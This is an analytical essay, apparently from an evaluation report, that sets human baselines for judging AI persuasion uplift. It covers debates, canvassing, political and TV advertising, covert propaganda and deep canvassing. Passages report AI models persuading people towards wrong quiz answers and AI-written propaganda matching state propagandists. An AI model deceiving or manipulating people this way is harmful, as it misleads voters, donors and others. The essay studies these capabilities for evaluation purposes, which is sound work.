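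The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is the fairer comparison for judging whether AI argues better than people, word for word. It is still the wrong one for most estimates of uplift, because much of what is new about AI is that it can answer an objection with 300 relevant words in under a second.

Even the slowed-down AI, with no advantage in speed, would be an improvement for most actors, including any organisation that cannot hire champions. It tied with the best-prepared group of humans, and a rough comparison across experiments puts it about 5 points ahead of ordinary crowd workers and nearly 3 ahead of the canvassers.

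The experiment also equalised the two sides only by restricting the AI. An evaluator could instead speed up the humans, by letting them paste prepared answers or by putting three people behind each conversation. That would show how much of the AI's lead a campaign could close by adding staff, which is the more useful baseline for a party or a state. Because the researchers changed length and delay together, the result cannot show which mattered. Testing a slow AI that wrote long replies would separate their effects.

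If the AI's lead depends on volume, it also depends on people reading what it writes. The AI averaged 294 words a reply over about 6.5 turns, which gave each participant roughly 1,900 words to read. Coached debaters averaged a little over 60 words a message over 4.7 turns, or roughly 300 words. Participants were paid about £12 an hour for their attention. Payment helps both kinds of persuader, so it does not bias the comparison in an obvious way, but someone glancing at a phone may read a debater's short replies and skip most of the AI's long ones. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) goes further and argues that success in such studies does not carry over to the real world, where an AI can win the debate but cannot make anyone listen.

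### The number of factual claims

The researchers think the AI was more persuasive because it makes more factual claims in a conversation. They used an automated system to extract every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and look each one up on the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale where each doubling counts the same, accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). Once the analysis accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference.

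Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the researchers slowed the AI down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much, and people found the slowed AI more human.

The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes the averages of a small number of groups, and a line through a few points often fits well. Nobody varied the number of claims on its own, so anything else that grows with length, such as detail or apparent effort, could explain part of the result.

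The coached debaters don't fit the explanation well either. Coaching raised their output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, implying a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made 12 claims but was no more persuasive. The difference between 12 and 37 claims went with about 4.2 points of attitude change. On the same logarithmic scale, the difference between 4.6 and 12 should be worth about 3.6 points, so the debaters must have made up those points in some other way, perhaps by choosing their few facts better. When the researchers included the slowed-down AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for a given number of claims, although that could be chance (p = 0.07). Claims probably explain much of the AI's lead over people, but they do not seem to explain what makes a person good at persuading.

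A claim can be checkable and still be false. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. An evaluator worried about misinformation would need to report the accuracy of the claims as well as the effect on attitudes.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether people would give up money, rather than just change an answer on a scale. Participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or the control chatbot. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Earlier work had found that conversations dense with information were less good at getting people to act, so the researchers changed the AI's instructions to have it explain what a donation concretely achieves.

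In the June version, the average gift rose by about 17 pence with the AI and 6 with the canvassers, against 21 and 7 in the revised version. Press reports of "nearly three times" come from the June figures. Because the canvasser effect is so small, the AI's lead in pence (about 15 in the revision and 11 in June) is a better figure to quote than the ratio. In the June analysis, the AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

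Of the four experiments, this one has the most realistic cause and professionals, but the stakes were tiny. The firm's past donors had given an average of about £36, while participants were giving away part of a pound they had just received. A canvasser's skill may lie in getting reluctant strangers to give their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues note that results may differ for large or recurring donations.

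Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, including six that the AI had not been told to use. The largest gap, 15 points, was on helping people form a plan to give. These ratings are weak evidence about why people gave, because people who have just donated may rate the whole conversation more favorably.

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered. A median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments, five since the canvassers' policy conversations and four and a half since the donation experiment. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 to divide, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much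 they gave.

If the AI's and the elite debaters' effects decay at the same rate, uplift measured as a difference shrinks, while uplift measured as a ratio stays the same. For example, if both effects shrink to a third of their original size, the AI's lead falls from 4.6 points to about 1.5. The immediate difference therefore overstates what the AI adds to a referendum campaign that has to persuade people months before the vote, but decay hardly matters for a fundraiser who collects the money at the end of the conversation.

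### Why other contests reached different verdicts

A year before this work, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found no clear difference between the plain model and ordinary people. They had 900 Americans from Prolific debate set topics for ten minutes, on randomly assigned sides, against either GPT-4 or another participant. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 21.9% higher against GPT-4 than against a human, but the interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%.

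The format probably held GPT-4 back. It was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the humans wrote more than it did. The slowed-down AI in the later experiment was similarly restricted, and both experiments ended close to a draw. A draw was easier to reach here, though, because the opponents were not selected or trained, and some were defending positions they did not believe in. GPT-4 is also older than any model Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Because the two experiments differ in model, length and opponent, nobody can say how much each contributed to the results.

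The 81.2% higher odds mentioned earlier are for a version of GPT-4 that had six facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, so this version was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The difference between the personalised GPT-4 and the plain one was not statistically significant (p = 0.07, first reported as 0.04). Only the personalised version clearly beat the humans, but that does not prove that the two versions differ from each other, so many readers were too quick to conclude that the personal information had made the difference.

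Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are weak if the humans have little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by paying both the persuaders and the people they tried to persuade for results. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct ones. Some took it alone as a control. The others chatted with a partner who argued for one of the answers, which was wrong for about half the questions. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

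Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the humans' 59.9%. These figures include people who would have chosen the same answer without advice, so comparing them with the control group is more informative. The control group, which answered alone, got 70.2% of the questions right. The persuasion rate divides each change from the control group by the share of answers that could have changed.

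| Persuader and direction | Change in correct answers | Answers that could change | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, towards the right answer | +12.2 points | 29.8% | 41% |
| Humans, towards the right answer | +7.8 points | 29.8% | 26% |
| Claude, towards the wrong answer | −15.1 points | 70.2% | 22% |
| Humans, towards the wrong answer | −7.8 points | 70.2% | 11% |

In raw points, Claude's lead was larger when it was misleading people (7.3 points against 4.4), but in persuasion rates, the lead was larger when Claude was telling the truth (about 15 points against 10). Only the raw-point comparison suggests that AI is especially good at deception. Liu and colleagues warn that because accuracy started high, there was less room to raise it than to lower it.

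Claude's lead also wore off. On the first question, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the humans' advice. Claude's rate then fell by about one point with each question while the humans' stayed level, so the lead was roughly 4 points by the tenth. This seems to be partly because people noticed Claude giving wrong answers. After a quiz taker had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. A single-question test would have found about three times the uplift measured at the tenth question. This difference matters when estimating what AI adds to a long relationship, such as the one between a swindler and a victim.

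A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, whose lead over humans was too small to distinguish from chance (62.6% against 59.3%). This experiment had no human persuaders of its own, so the researchers compared DeepSeek's results with those of the humans in the first experiment, using the two types of question that both quizzes shared. This is a borrowed baseline, meaning a human effect from one study compared with an AI result from another. DeepSeek's lead may have been small because it is less persuasive than Claude, or because the second group of quiz takers was harder to persuade.

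Message length explains less of the AI's advantage in the quiz than in the policy conversations. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, but length no longer predicted success once the researchers controlled for other features of the text. The use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" still did. That makes some sense, since someone unsure of a trivia answer has little to go on except how certain the other person sounds. The analysis was exploratory and only counted words, so it is weak evidence at most. Still, the AI's advantage may have different causes in different tasks, and evaluators should not assume that limiting message length would remove it in all of them.

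Skilled people roughly matched an AI model in one formal debating contest. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 Oxford-style debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters, with five raters scoring each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants, whereas no individual outperformed the AI in the separate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. With at most 500 verdicts, the margin of error on the win rate is at least 4 percentage points either way. The ranking is also imprecise because each human had only about five debates.

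The two results conflict less than they seem to. Raters in the Oxford-style debates were spectators who judged which side had argued better, and they could not raise their own objections for the AI to answer. They scored the model higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, and about equal for evidence and convincingness. Their own opinions tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, but a verdict on a debate is still closer to a rating of persuasiveness than to a measured change of mind. The debates also used a weaker model than the newest ones in the later experiments.

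*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, pooled 12 results from seven earlier studies and found essentially no difference between AI and humans, with an average of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (p = 0.53). But about 76% of the variation between the results was beyond what chance would produce, so the studies were not all measuring the same thing. Seven of the results came from single written messages rather than conversations, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Nearly half of the 17,422 participants were in the study by Chen and colleagues, which compared AI with campaign video. Other studies compared AI with crowd workers or real propaganda.

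The meta-analysts tried to explain the variation in results by AI model, format and subject. None of these was significant on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. A statistical model with several factors can fairly easily reach a figure that high when it has only 12 results to fit. The search for studies ended in May 2025, about five months before Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments, so the average includes no contest between a recent AI model and a trained human persuader.

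## The baseline for political messaging

Professional canvassers moved opinion on policy by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in text conversations run by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Canvassers working for real campaigns in the weeks before an election usually persuade almost nobody. The measured effect of skilled political contact mostly ranges from zero to about ten points, depending on what the campaign asks for, when it asks and how much attention people pay. The same chatbot can look harmless or alarming depending on which figure in that range an evaluator compares it with.

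### Contact before a general election

The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts a random subset of the voters it hopes to persuade and researchers compare them with the rest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing American studies with nine of their own. The studies covered letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, and online and television advertisements. Where possible, they estimated the effect on people the campaign had reached, so failure to reach voters is not the main reason the estimated effects are small.

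In the existing studies, campaign contact during the last two months of a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800. The upper end of the interval is about one voter in 175.

Face-to-face conversation seemed the most likely exception, because it raises turnout more than other contact does. But the eight older studies of personal contact close to an election were too imprecise to settle the question, with an average effect of −2 points and a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door across the United States. It recruited voters by post for online surveys on many subjects, then sent canvassers to them with either a persuasive script or, as the control, an unrelated one. In the persuasive script,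 canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. In most of the studies, the researchers compared only people who had come to the door, who couldn't have known beforehand which script they would hear.

With the new studies included, personal contact in the last two months gained 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66), and letters, leaflets and advertisements gained 0.28 (−0.27 to 0.83). Bad canvassing probably doesn't explain these small effects, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points. Its canvassing in North Carolina in 2016 also raised turnout by nearly two points, an effect 43% larger than expected from earlier research.

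The experiments randomised individual voters or households, and an opponent who doesn't know who is in which group cannot aim a reply at only one group. So these results also don't mean that rival campaigns cancel each other out. The voters were hearing from both sides, and an extra visit still made no difference on average.

Some campaigns can do better than average by finding the few voters who are open to persuasion. Working America ran early experiments in 2016 to see which groups responded, then sent its canvassers to those groups. In one state, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017), this brought an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with targeting based on polls and experience. But the later measurements were not randomised, and Kalla and Broockman concede that the few positive results near election day could be flukes. Zero is about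 right as a baseline for an ordinary campaign, but probably a little too low for one with the money and time to run such experiments.

### What the ballot paper shows, and when people are asked

The picture changes once the election has no party labels or lies further off. Kalla and Broockman's averages from the existing studies, all in percentage points of the share supporting the campaign's side, are:

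| Election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Only the interval for ballot measures is entirely above zero. Kalla and Broockman also describe the effects in primaries and of early contact as clear, but these pooled intervals don't support so strong a reading. The average for early contact becomes clearly positive, at 3.16 points, when they leave out one large study that found little effect, but excluding a study because its result differs from the others is weak support for a firm conclusion.

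Studies that followed the same campaign over time are more convincing. In August 2016, Working America's canvass in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points when measured immediately afterward, but the effect had disappeared by election day. In a set of state legislative races, letters sent months before the vote raised support by 3 points, but the gain was gone when researchers surveyed the same people again. Letters sent close to the election had no clear effect even at first. A burst of television advertising for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, and the effect wore off within a week.

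Kalla and Broockman argue that most voters can already choose by party label, and that by November they have learned from the news any other facts they care to remember. Ballot measures and primary candidates have no party labels beside them. One of Kalla and Broockman's experiments offers a small test of this explanation. Canvassers in North Carolina talked with voters about the races for president and the Senate, then left leaflets about two other races. The leaflets seem to have gained about 9 points for a candidate in the officially nonpartisan state Supreme Court race, and 3 or 4 points for a candidate for governor, though the second estimate is uncertain.

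For claims about AI, the timing and the issue therefore matter as much as the persuader. A developer might test a chatbot on an obscure policy in a spring with little campaigning, then compare the result with what canvassers achieved in the October before a presidential election. The persuader, the issue and the timing would all differ, and the developer would attribute the effects of all three to the model.

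### Advertisements shown in surveys

Most results on AI persuasion come from surveys, so the closest human baseline is a professional message also shown in a survey. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans. In most weeks between March and election day, they recruited a new sample and showed each person either one or two current campaign advertisements or, as a control, a car insurance advertisement. They then asked participants to rate the candidates and say how they intended to vote.

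The average advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. It moved the share intending to vote the desired way by 0.7 percentage points, though that effect could be due to chance. A correction notice, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, lists eight wrong figures in the paper and changes none of its conclusions. It lowers the largest positive result in any single week from more than half a scale point to 0.432. With about 1,000 people a week, chance can produce an estimate nine times the true average, so a single small study that finds a very large effect from an advertisement or a chatbot may be overstating it.

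The party-label theory fits these results less well. General-election advertisements moved ratings by 0.123 scale points more than primary ones did, contrary to the theory, although this difference too could be due to chance. The evidence on timing is mixed. In one analysis, the effect on votes fell by 0.9 points a month as the campaign went on, but seven advertisements that the researchers retested in different weeks worked about equally well each time. People who have just watched a video in a survey may respond to it much the same in October as in April, even though voters at home do not.

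Campaigns' own tests give somewhat larger figures. Hewitt and colleagues analysed an archive of 146 experiments with about half a million respondents in total. The experiments were all run on the testing platform Swayable for Democratic or other left-leaning groups. Control groups watched a public service video on a topic such as texting while driving. Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted these ratings to a 0–100 scale.

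| Advertisements for | Average effect on vote intention | Typical spread between advertisements (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional and state races, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Congressional and state races, 2020 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| The presidency, 2020 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The archive is complete, so no campaign could hide its failures. The 2018 figure is the least reliable of the three, because many people who had not seen an advertisement said they had no opinion of the candidate, and the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis. But the order of the figures makes sense, since a voter who has never heard of a candidate for the state legislature can learn something from a 30-second video, while hardly anyone had anything left to learn about Donald Trump.

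Since campaigns test their advertisements and run the winners, the average advertisement is too low a baseline for a well-run campaign. The best of five randomly drawn advertisements is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. If testing always identified the best one, a 2018 campaign that made five would gain about 3.9 points (2.3 + 1.16 × 1.4) instead of 2.3, and a 2020 presidential campaign about 1.2 instead of 0.8. Real tests are imperfect, so the true gain is smaller. It is also hard to pick winners without testing. Hewitt and colleagues tried to predict them from features such as tone, messenger, emotion and the use of facts, but almost no feature that predicted success in one election did so in the next.

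An advertisement that moves people by a point in a survey will move them less at home, because survey respondents have agreed to watch and answer a minute later. If half of the people who receive an advertisement with a 0.8-point survey effect at home pay attention to it, and half of the effect lasts until election day, the advertisement would gain 0.2 points, too little for most field experiments to detect. Hewitt and colleagues expect such a drop, and they start their simulations of campaign spending from the published cost of winning a vote through television, about $200, instead of from the survey effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertisements under ordinary viewing conditions, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and measured actual vote share in randomly assigned precincts. They found only a small effect, which they estimated fairly precisely.

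### Long conversations about prejudice

One kind of human contact, now known as deep canvassing, has produced large, lasting effects. Broockman and Kalla (2016) measured its effects in Miami, where activists feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. In 2015, 56 canvassers talked with voters about the law for about ten minutes each. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people's lives might resemble that experience. Voters in the control group talked about recycling.

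Among the 501 people who came to the door, those who had the conversation felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale that rates feelings like a temperature. The effect on acceptance lasted at least three months. Support for the law did not differ between the groups at first. After six weeks, when the survey began including a definition of "transgender", support was 0.36 points higher among those who had the conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3, or 6 points out of 100. It stayed higher after everyone had watched an advertisement attacking such laws.

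Later, larger trials have found smaller effects than the Miami trial. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. The effects were 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations, which would be roughly 1 to 2.5 points on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, a common value. The effect in the first experiment lasted at least four months. An evaluator who relies only on the Miami result to show what good canvassers can do will set the human baseline several times too high.

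The first experiment also helps to separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content. Some canvassers used only arguments, while others had otherwise identical conversations and also exchanged personal stories without passing judgement. Only the conversations with stories changed anyone's views, so ten minutes of attention isn't enough by itself, at least on subjects that involve people's self-image. Kalla and Broockman (2023) later tried to separate the effects of different kinds of story in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*. The evidence favoured "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experience of someone from the group concerned.

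This is hard to compare with the contests in the last section, where AI systems moved people by about 13 points with little but facts and arguments. The topics differ, and attitudes to immigrants are harder to shift than opinions on an unfamiliar British policy proposal. The deep canvassers' surveys also came days, weeks or months after the visit, from what looked like an unconnected pollster, while the chatbot's came minutes later on the same screen. Nobody has yet tested the same arguments under both procedures, so part of the gap between AI and doorstep canvassing may come from how the effects were measured.

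### Covert propaganda

The human baseline for state propaganda spread under false names is a large group of people writing posts. During the 2016 election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Some posed as liberals and tried to talk other liberals out of voting for Hillary Clinton. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for about 70% of the exposure, which was heaviest among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the agency's posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

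The Agency's posts mostly reached people who already opposed Clinton, so there were few minds to change. But the study was observational and covered one platform, so it can't rule out a small effect, or an effect on a group too small to show up in a survey. The study provides a baseline for one poorly targeted operation, and a better-run one might have had more effect.

Mass-media propaganda can have very large effects. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) studied RTLM, the radio station that urged Rwandans to attack the Tutsi minority in 1994. Hills block radio signals, so some villages could hear the station and similar ones nearby could not. The paper compared how many people in each group of villages were later prosecuted for taking part in the killings, and attributed about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. In a peaceful democracy, *The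 Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points of the vote in American towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000. The paper estimates that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how viewers are counted.

Unlike the Russian accounts, both stations had an audience that chose to tune in every day for months. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a single message. They matter because a chatbot that people consult every day may resemble a radio station more than a leaflet. They also set a high baseline for AI to beat when an actor already controls a broadcaster.

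### AI against professional text

The simplest test of AI against human propagandists compares short articles from each, using the same readers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. They then had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles making the same points. Among Americans who read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

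The uplift from replacing the propagandist with the model was therefore about −4 points. It rose to around zero or a little above when a person improved the prompt and threw out the articles that missed the point. That was an early sign that a propagandist with a model might do better than either alone. The human effect of 23 points is far above anything in the field experiments on elections. Most readers had probably never considered these claims, they had just read an article asserting them, and the study measured the rise in the share who agreed. As a persuasion rate, the human effect is about 30% (23 / 75.6).

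GPT-3 is now outdated, and later work has compared better models with professionals. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recruited eight consultants who worked, or had worked, in political messaging strategy. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three on each side of three disputed American issues. GPT-4 wrote messages of the same average length. 4,955 Democrats and Republicans each read three messages, or none if they were in the control group, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

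GPT-4 was ahead by 3.0 points when the messages argued for the stated position and by 2.4 when they argued against it. Sorting the results by political side tells a different story:

| Position argued | GPT-4's lead over the consultants |
|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 points |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 points |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | 6.3 points |
| Elections are not rigged | 0.9 points |
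| Deportations are a bad solution | −0.1 points |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 points |

The simple average of the differences is 4.6 points for the three right-wing positions and 0.8 for the three left-wing ones, and none of the left-wing differences is clearly more than chance. All the consultants were Democrats, because conservative consultants had proved hard to recruit, and they probably struggled to argue for deportations as well as someone who believes in them. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the consultants had written less for the right-wing positions, and found that they hadn't. The uplift of GPT-4 was therefore close to zero for a Democratic campaign that hires Democratic consultants, but it is unknown for a Republican campaign because no one that campaign would have hired took part.

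The consultants may have been below their best even when writing for their own side. They seldom write 8 to 12 sentences of continuous argument, and on a real campaign they would work in a team for weeks. GPT-4 was probably below its best too, since it wrote from a two-line prompt and nobody tested its drafts. Telling the model to write in the style of the reader's own party made no clear difference overall. Readers could not tell who had written what. Those who read only human messages named an AI as the likely author 25% of the time, compared with 22% across the whole study.

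*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) documents the one case of a real propagandist switching to AI. DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and had ties to a Russian influence operation, began using OpenAI's models in September 2023 to rewrite articles from other outlets. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. When the researchers showed people articles from before and after the switch, the later ones were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. By this measure, the site gained output but no uplift per reader. Because the study compares a single site before and after the switch, other changes at the time may have contributed to the results, and more articles do not necessarily mean more readers.

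The studies of written text suggest that AI had matched professionals by about 2023 and perhaps surpassed some of them. They don't show the 4-to-6-point leads that AI had over canvassers and debaters in conversation.

### When a change of medium passes for AI uplift

The much larger effects reported since 2025 come from conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogue*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections. Trump supporters who talked with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to a news agency report in Vanguard, and supporters of the opposing side in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10. About one in 25 American respondents changed their stated vote, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. All respondents knew they were talking to an AI.

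Lin and colleagues put the chatbot's effect in the United States at roughly four times that of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. They didn't show anyone an advertisement themselves, and the comparison differs in more than the persuader. The advertisements were short videos, while the chatbot held a conversation of several minutes. The chatbot's 4-point effect is for people who favoured the other candidate, while the advertisement averages cover all viewers. The ratio also depends on which advertising study is used. The chatbot looks nearly five times as strong as the 2020 presidential advertisements in the archive of Hewitt and colleagues, which had an effect of 0.8 points. It looks about 30 times as strong as the advertisements in the field experiments, which had an effect of 0.13 points, but all of that increase comes from comparing a survey with real life. When Chen and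 colleagues showed real campaign advertisements to people from the same pool as their chatbot's users, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct evidence on how much conversation by itself adds to persuasion. In this very large British study, the same models either talked with people or gave them a fixed message of about 200 words. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the fixed message for one model and 52% for another. Because the same model produced both, none of this gap is a difference between AI and humans. If a model writes exactly as well as a consultant, an evaluator who compares the model in conversation with the consultant's written message will still find the model 1.4 or 1.5 times as persuasive.

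Written out, the comparison has two parts:

E(AI conversation) − E(human text) = [E(AI conversation) − E(AI text)] + [E(AI text) − E(human text)]

The first bracket is the gain from the medium and the second is the gain from the author. They separate cleanly only if a study includes AI text, and a full account needs human conversation too, because people may gain more or less from a conversation than the model does. With invented figures for the rise in average agreement:

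| Invented case | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 3 points | 3 points |
| Text conversation | 5 points | 6 points |

The AI's conversation is 3 points more persuasive than the human leaflet, but only one point more persuasive than a human conversation. The AI's leaflet is no more persuasive than the human one.

The one-point uplift applies to a party with 500 volunteers who already text voters, because it could have had the conversations anyway. A fringe group that could never have paid for conversations, and would have sent the leaflet instead, gains all three points. The change of medium is a real part of that group's uplift, but it means that not all three points should be credited to the model's skill.

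Decay can mislead in the same way if the AI effect and the human baseline are measured at different times. David Rand of Cornell, a senior author on both papers, told the agency that about half of the chatbots' effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. A third of 4 points is about 1.3 points, which is still more than usually remains of the effect of campaign contact by election day. However, people in a survey that doesn't mention the election again avoid much of what would otherwise weaken the effect.

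### Ranges to use

The ranges below are judgements based on the studies above. Evaluators can use them as a rough human baseline before running an experiment, and readers can use them to check whether someone else's baseline is plausible. "Share" means the percentage of people who support, vote or agree, and "average" means the average attitude on a 0–100 scale.

| Human contact | Measure | Defensible range |
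|---|---|---|
| Letters and advertisements for a candidate, last two months of a general election | Share | 0 to 0.8 points |
| Calls and doorstep visits for a candidate, same period | Share | 0 to 1.7 points |
| Any of these earlier on, measured at once | Share | 0 to 5 points, mostly gone by election day |
| Contact in a primary | Share | 0 to 10 points |
| Contact on a ballot measure | Share | 1 to 5 points |
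| Candidate's video advertisement shown in a survey | Average | 0.8 to 2.3 points, up to about 4 for the best of several |
| Deep canvassing on prejudice | Average | 1 to 3 points, with one early result of 10 |
| Text conversation with a skilled stranger in a paid survey, on policy | Average | 7 to 10 points |
| Propaganda article on an unfamiliar claim, read in a survey | Share | about 23 points, from one study |
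| Covert posts in an ordinary social media feed | Both | no detectable effect, but no randomised estimate |

The lower limits are set at zero, although several of the statistical intervals go below it, because a campaign that expected to lose votes by contacting people wouldn't contact them. The range for primaries is wide because the studies are few and small, so a new experiment on primaries would be more useful than another on presidential advertisements. The table has no row for a consultant's short text. The effect of such a text varies so much with the issue, and with whether the writer believes the argument, that an evaluator should commission several and measure them alongside the AI.

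## The baseline for commercial advertising

Because companies record their sales, commercial advertising has a firmer human baseline than politics for large, established brands on television. The typical effect of those ads is small. But for most single campaigns, even the advertiser can't measure precisely what its agency's work achieved.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

The usual measure of advertising's effect is its elasticity, the percentage change in sales caused by a one percent change in advertising. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated it for 288 American brands of packaged goods. The estimates include later sales as well as immediate ones, assuming that an advertisement's influence fades by 10 percent each week.

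The researchers matched weekly sales in 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014 with records of how many households in each local television market saw each brand's advertisements. The advertising wasn't randomised, and companies advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so the researchers compared each store with itself over time and removed seasonal patterns and national trends. The remaining variation in advertising came largely from how agencies buy airtime. They buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk for many clients, and stations sell leftover slots in bundles. A brand can therefore get extra exposure in one city for reasons that have little to do with demand there.

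These adjustments cut the median elasticity from 0.030 to 0.014. The mean was 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero. Comparing stores on either side of a border between two television markets gave almost the same result. Earlier reviews of published studies had put the average above 0.15, perhaps because studies that found large effects were more likely to be published.

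A brand with the study's median yearly sales of $341 million and median television spending of $10.5 million would spend another $1.05 million to advertise 10% more. At an elasticity of 0.014, sales would rise by 0.14%, or about $477,000. If the manufacturer's margin is 30% of the retail price, it would earn an extra $143,000 before the added advertising cost and lose about $907,000 after it. The brand would need an elasticity of about 0.10 to break even, so a manager who believed the older reviews would have expected the extra advertising to be profitable.

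At that margin, the advertising in an average week lost money for 88% of the brands, and the median brand lost 88 cents of each dollar spent. Compared with never advertising, the whole schedule made back its cost for 34% of brands, although for more than half it was unclear from the data whether the schedule made or lost money. These percentages are shares of brands, so they don't show how much of all television spending was unprofitable.

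An AI system that doubled the effect of the median brand's advertisements would raise the elasticity to 0.028. That is an uplift ratio of 2, but the extra advertising would still lose money. The study covered brands that most shoppers already knew, so advertising may have a stronger effect for new products.

### Why large experiments leave the return uncertain

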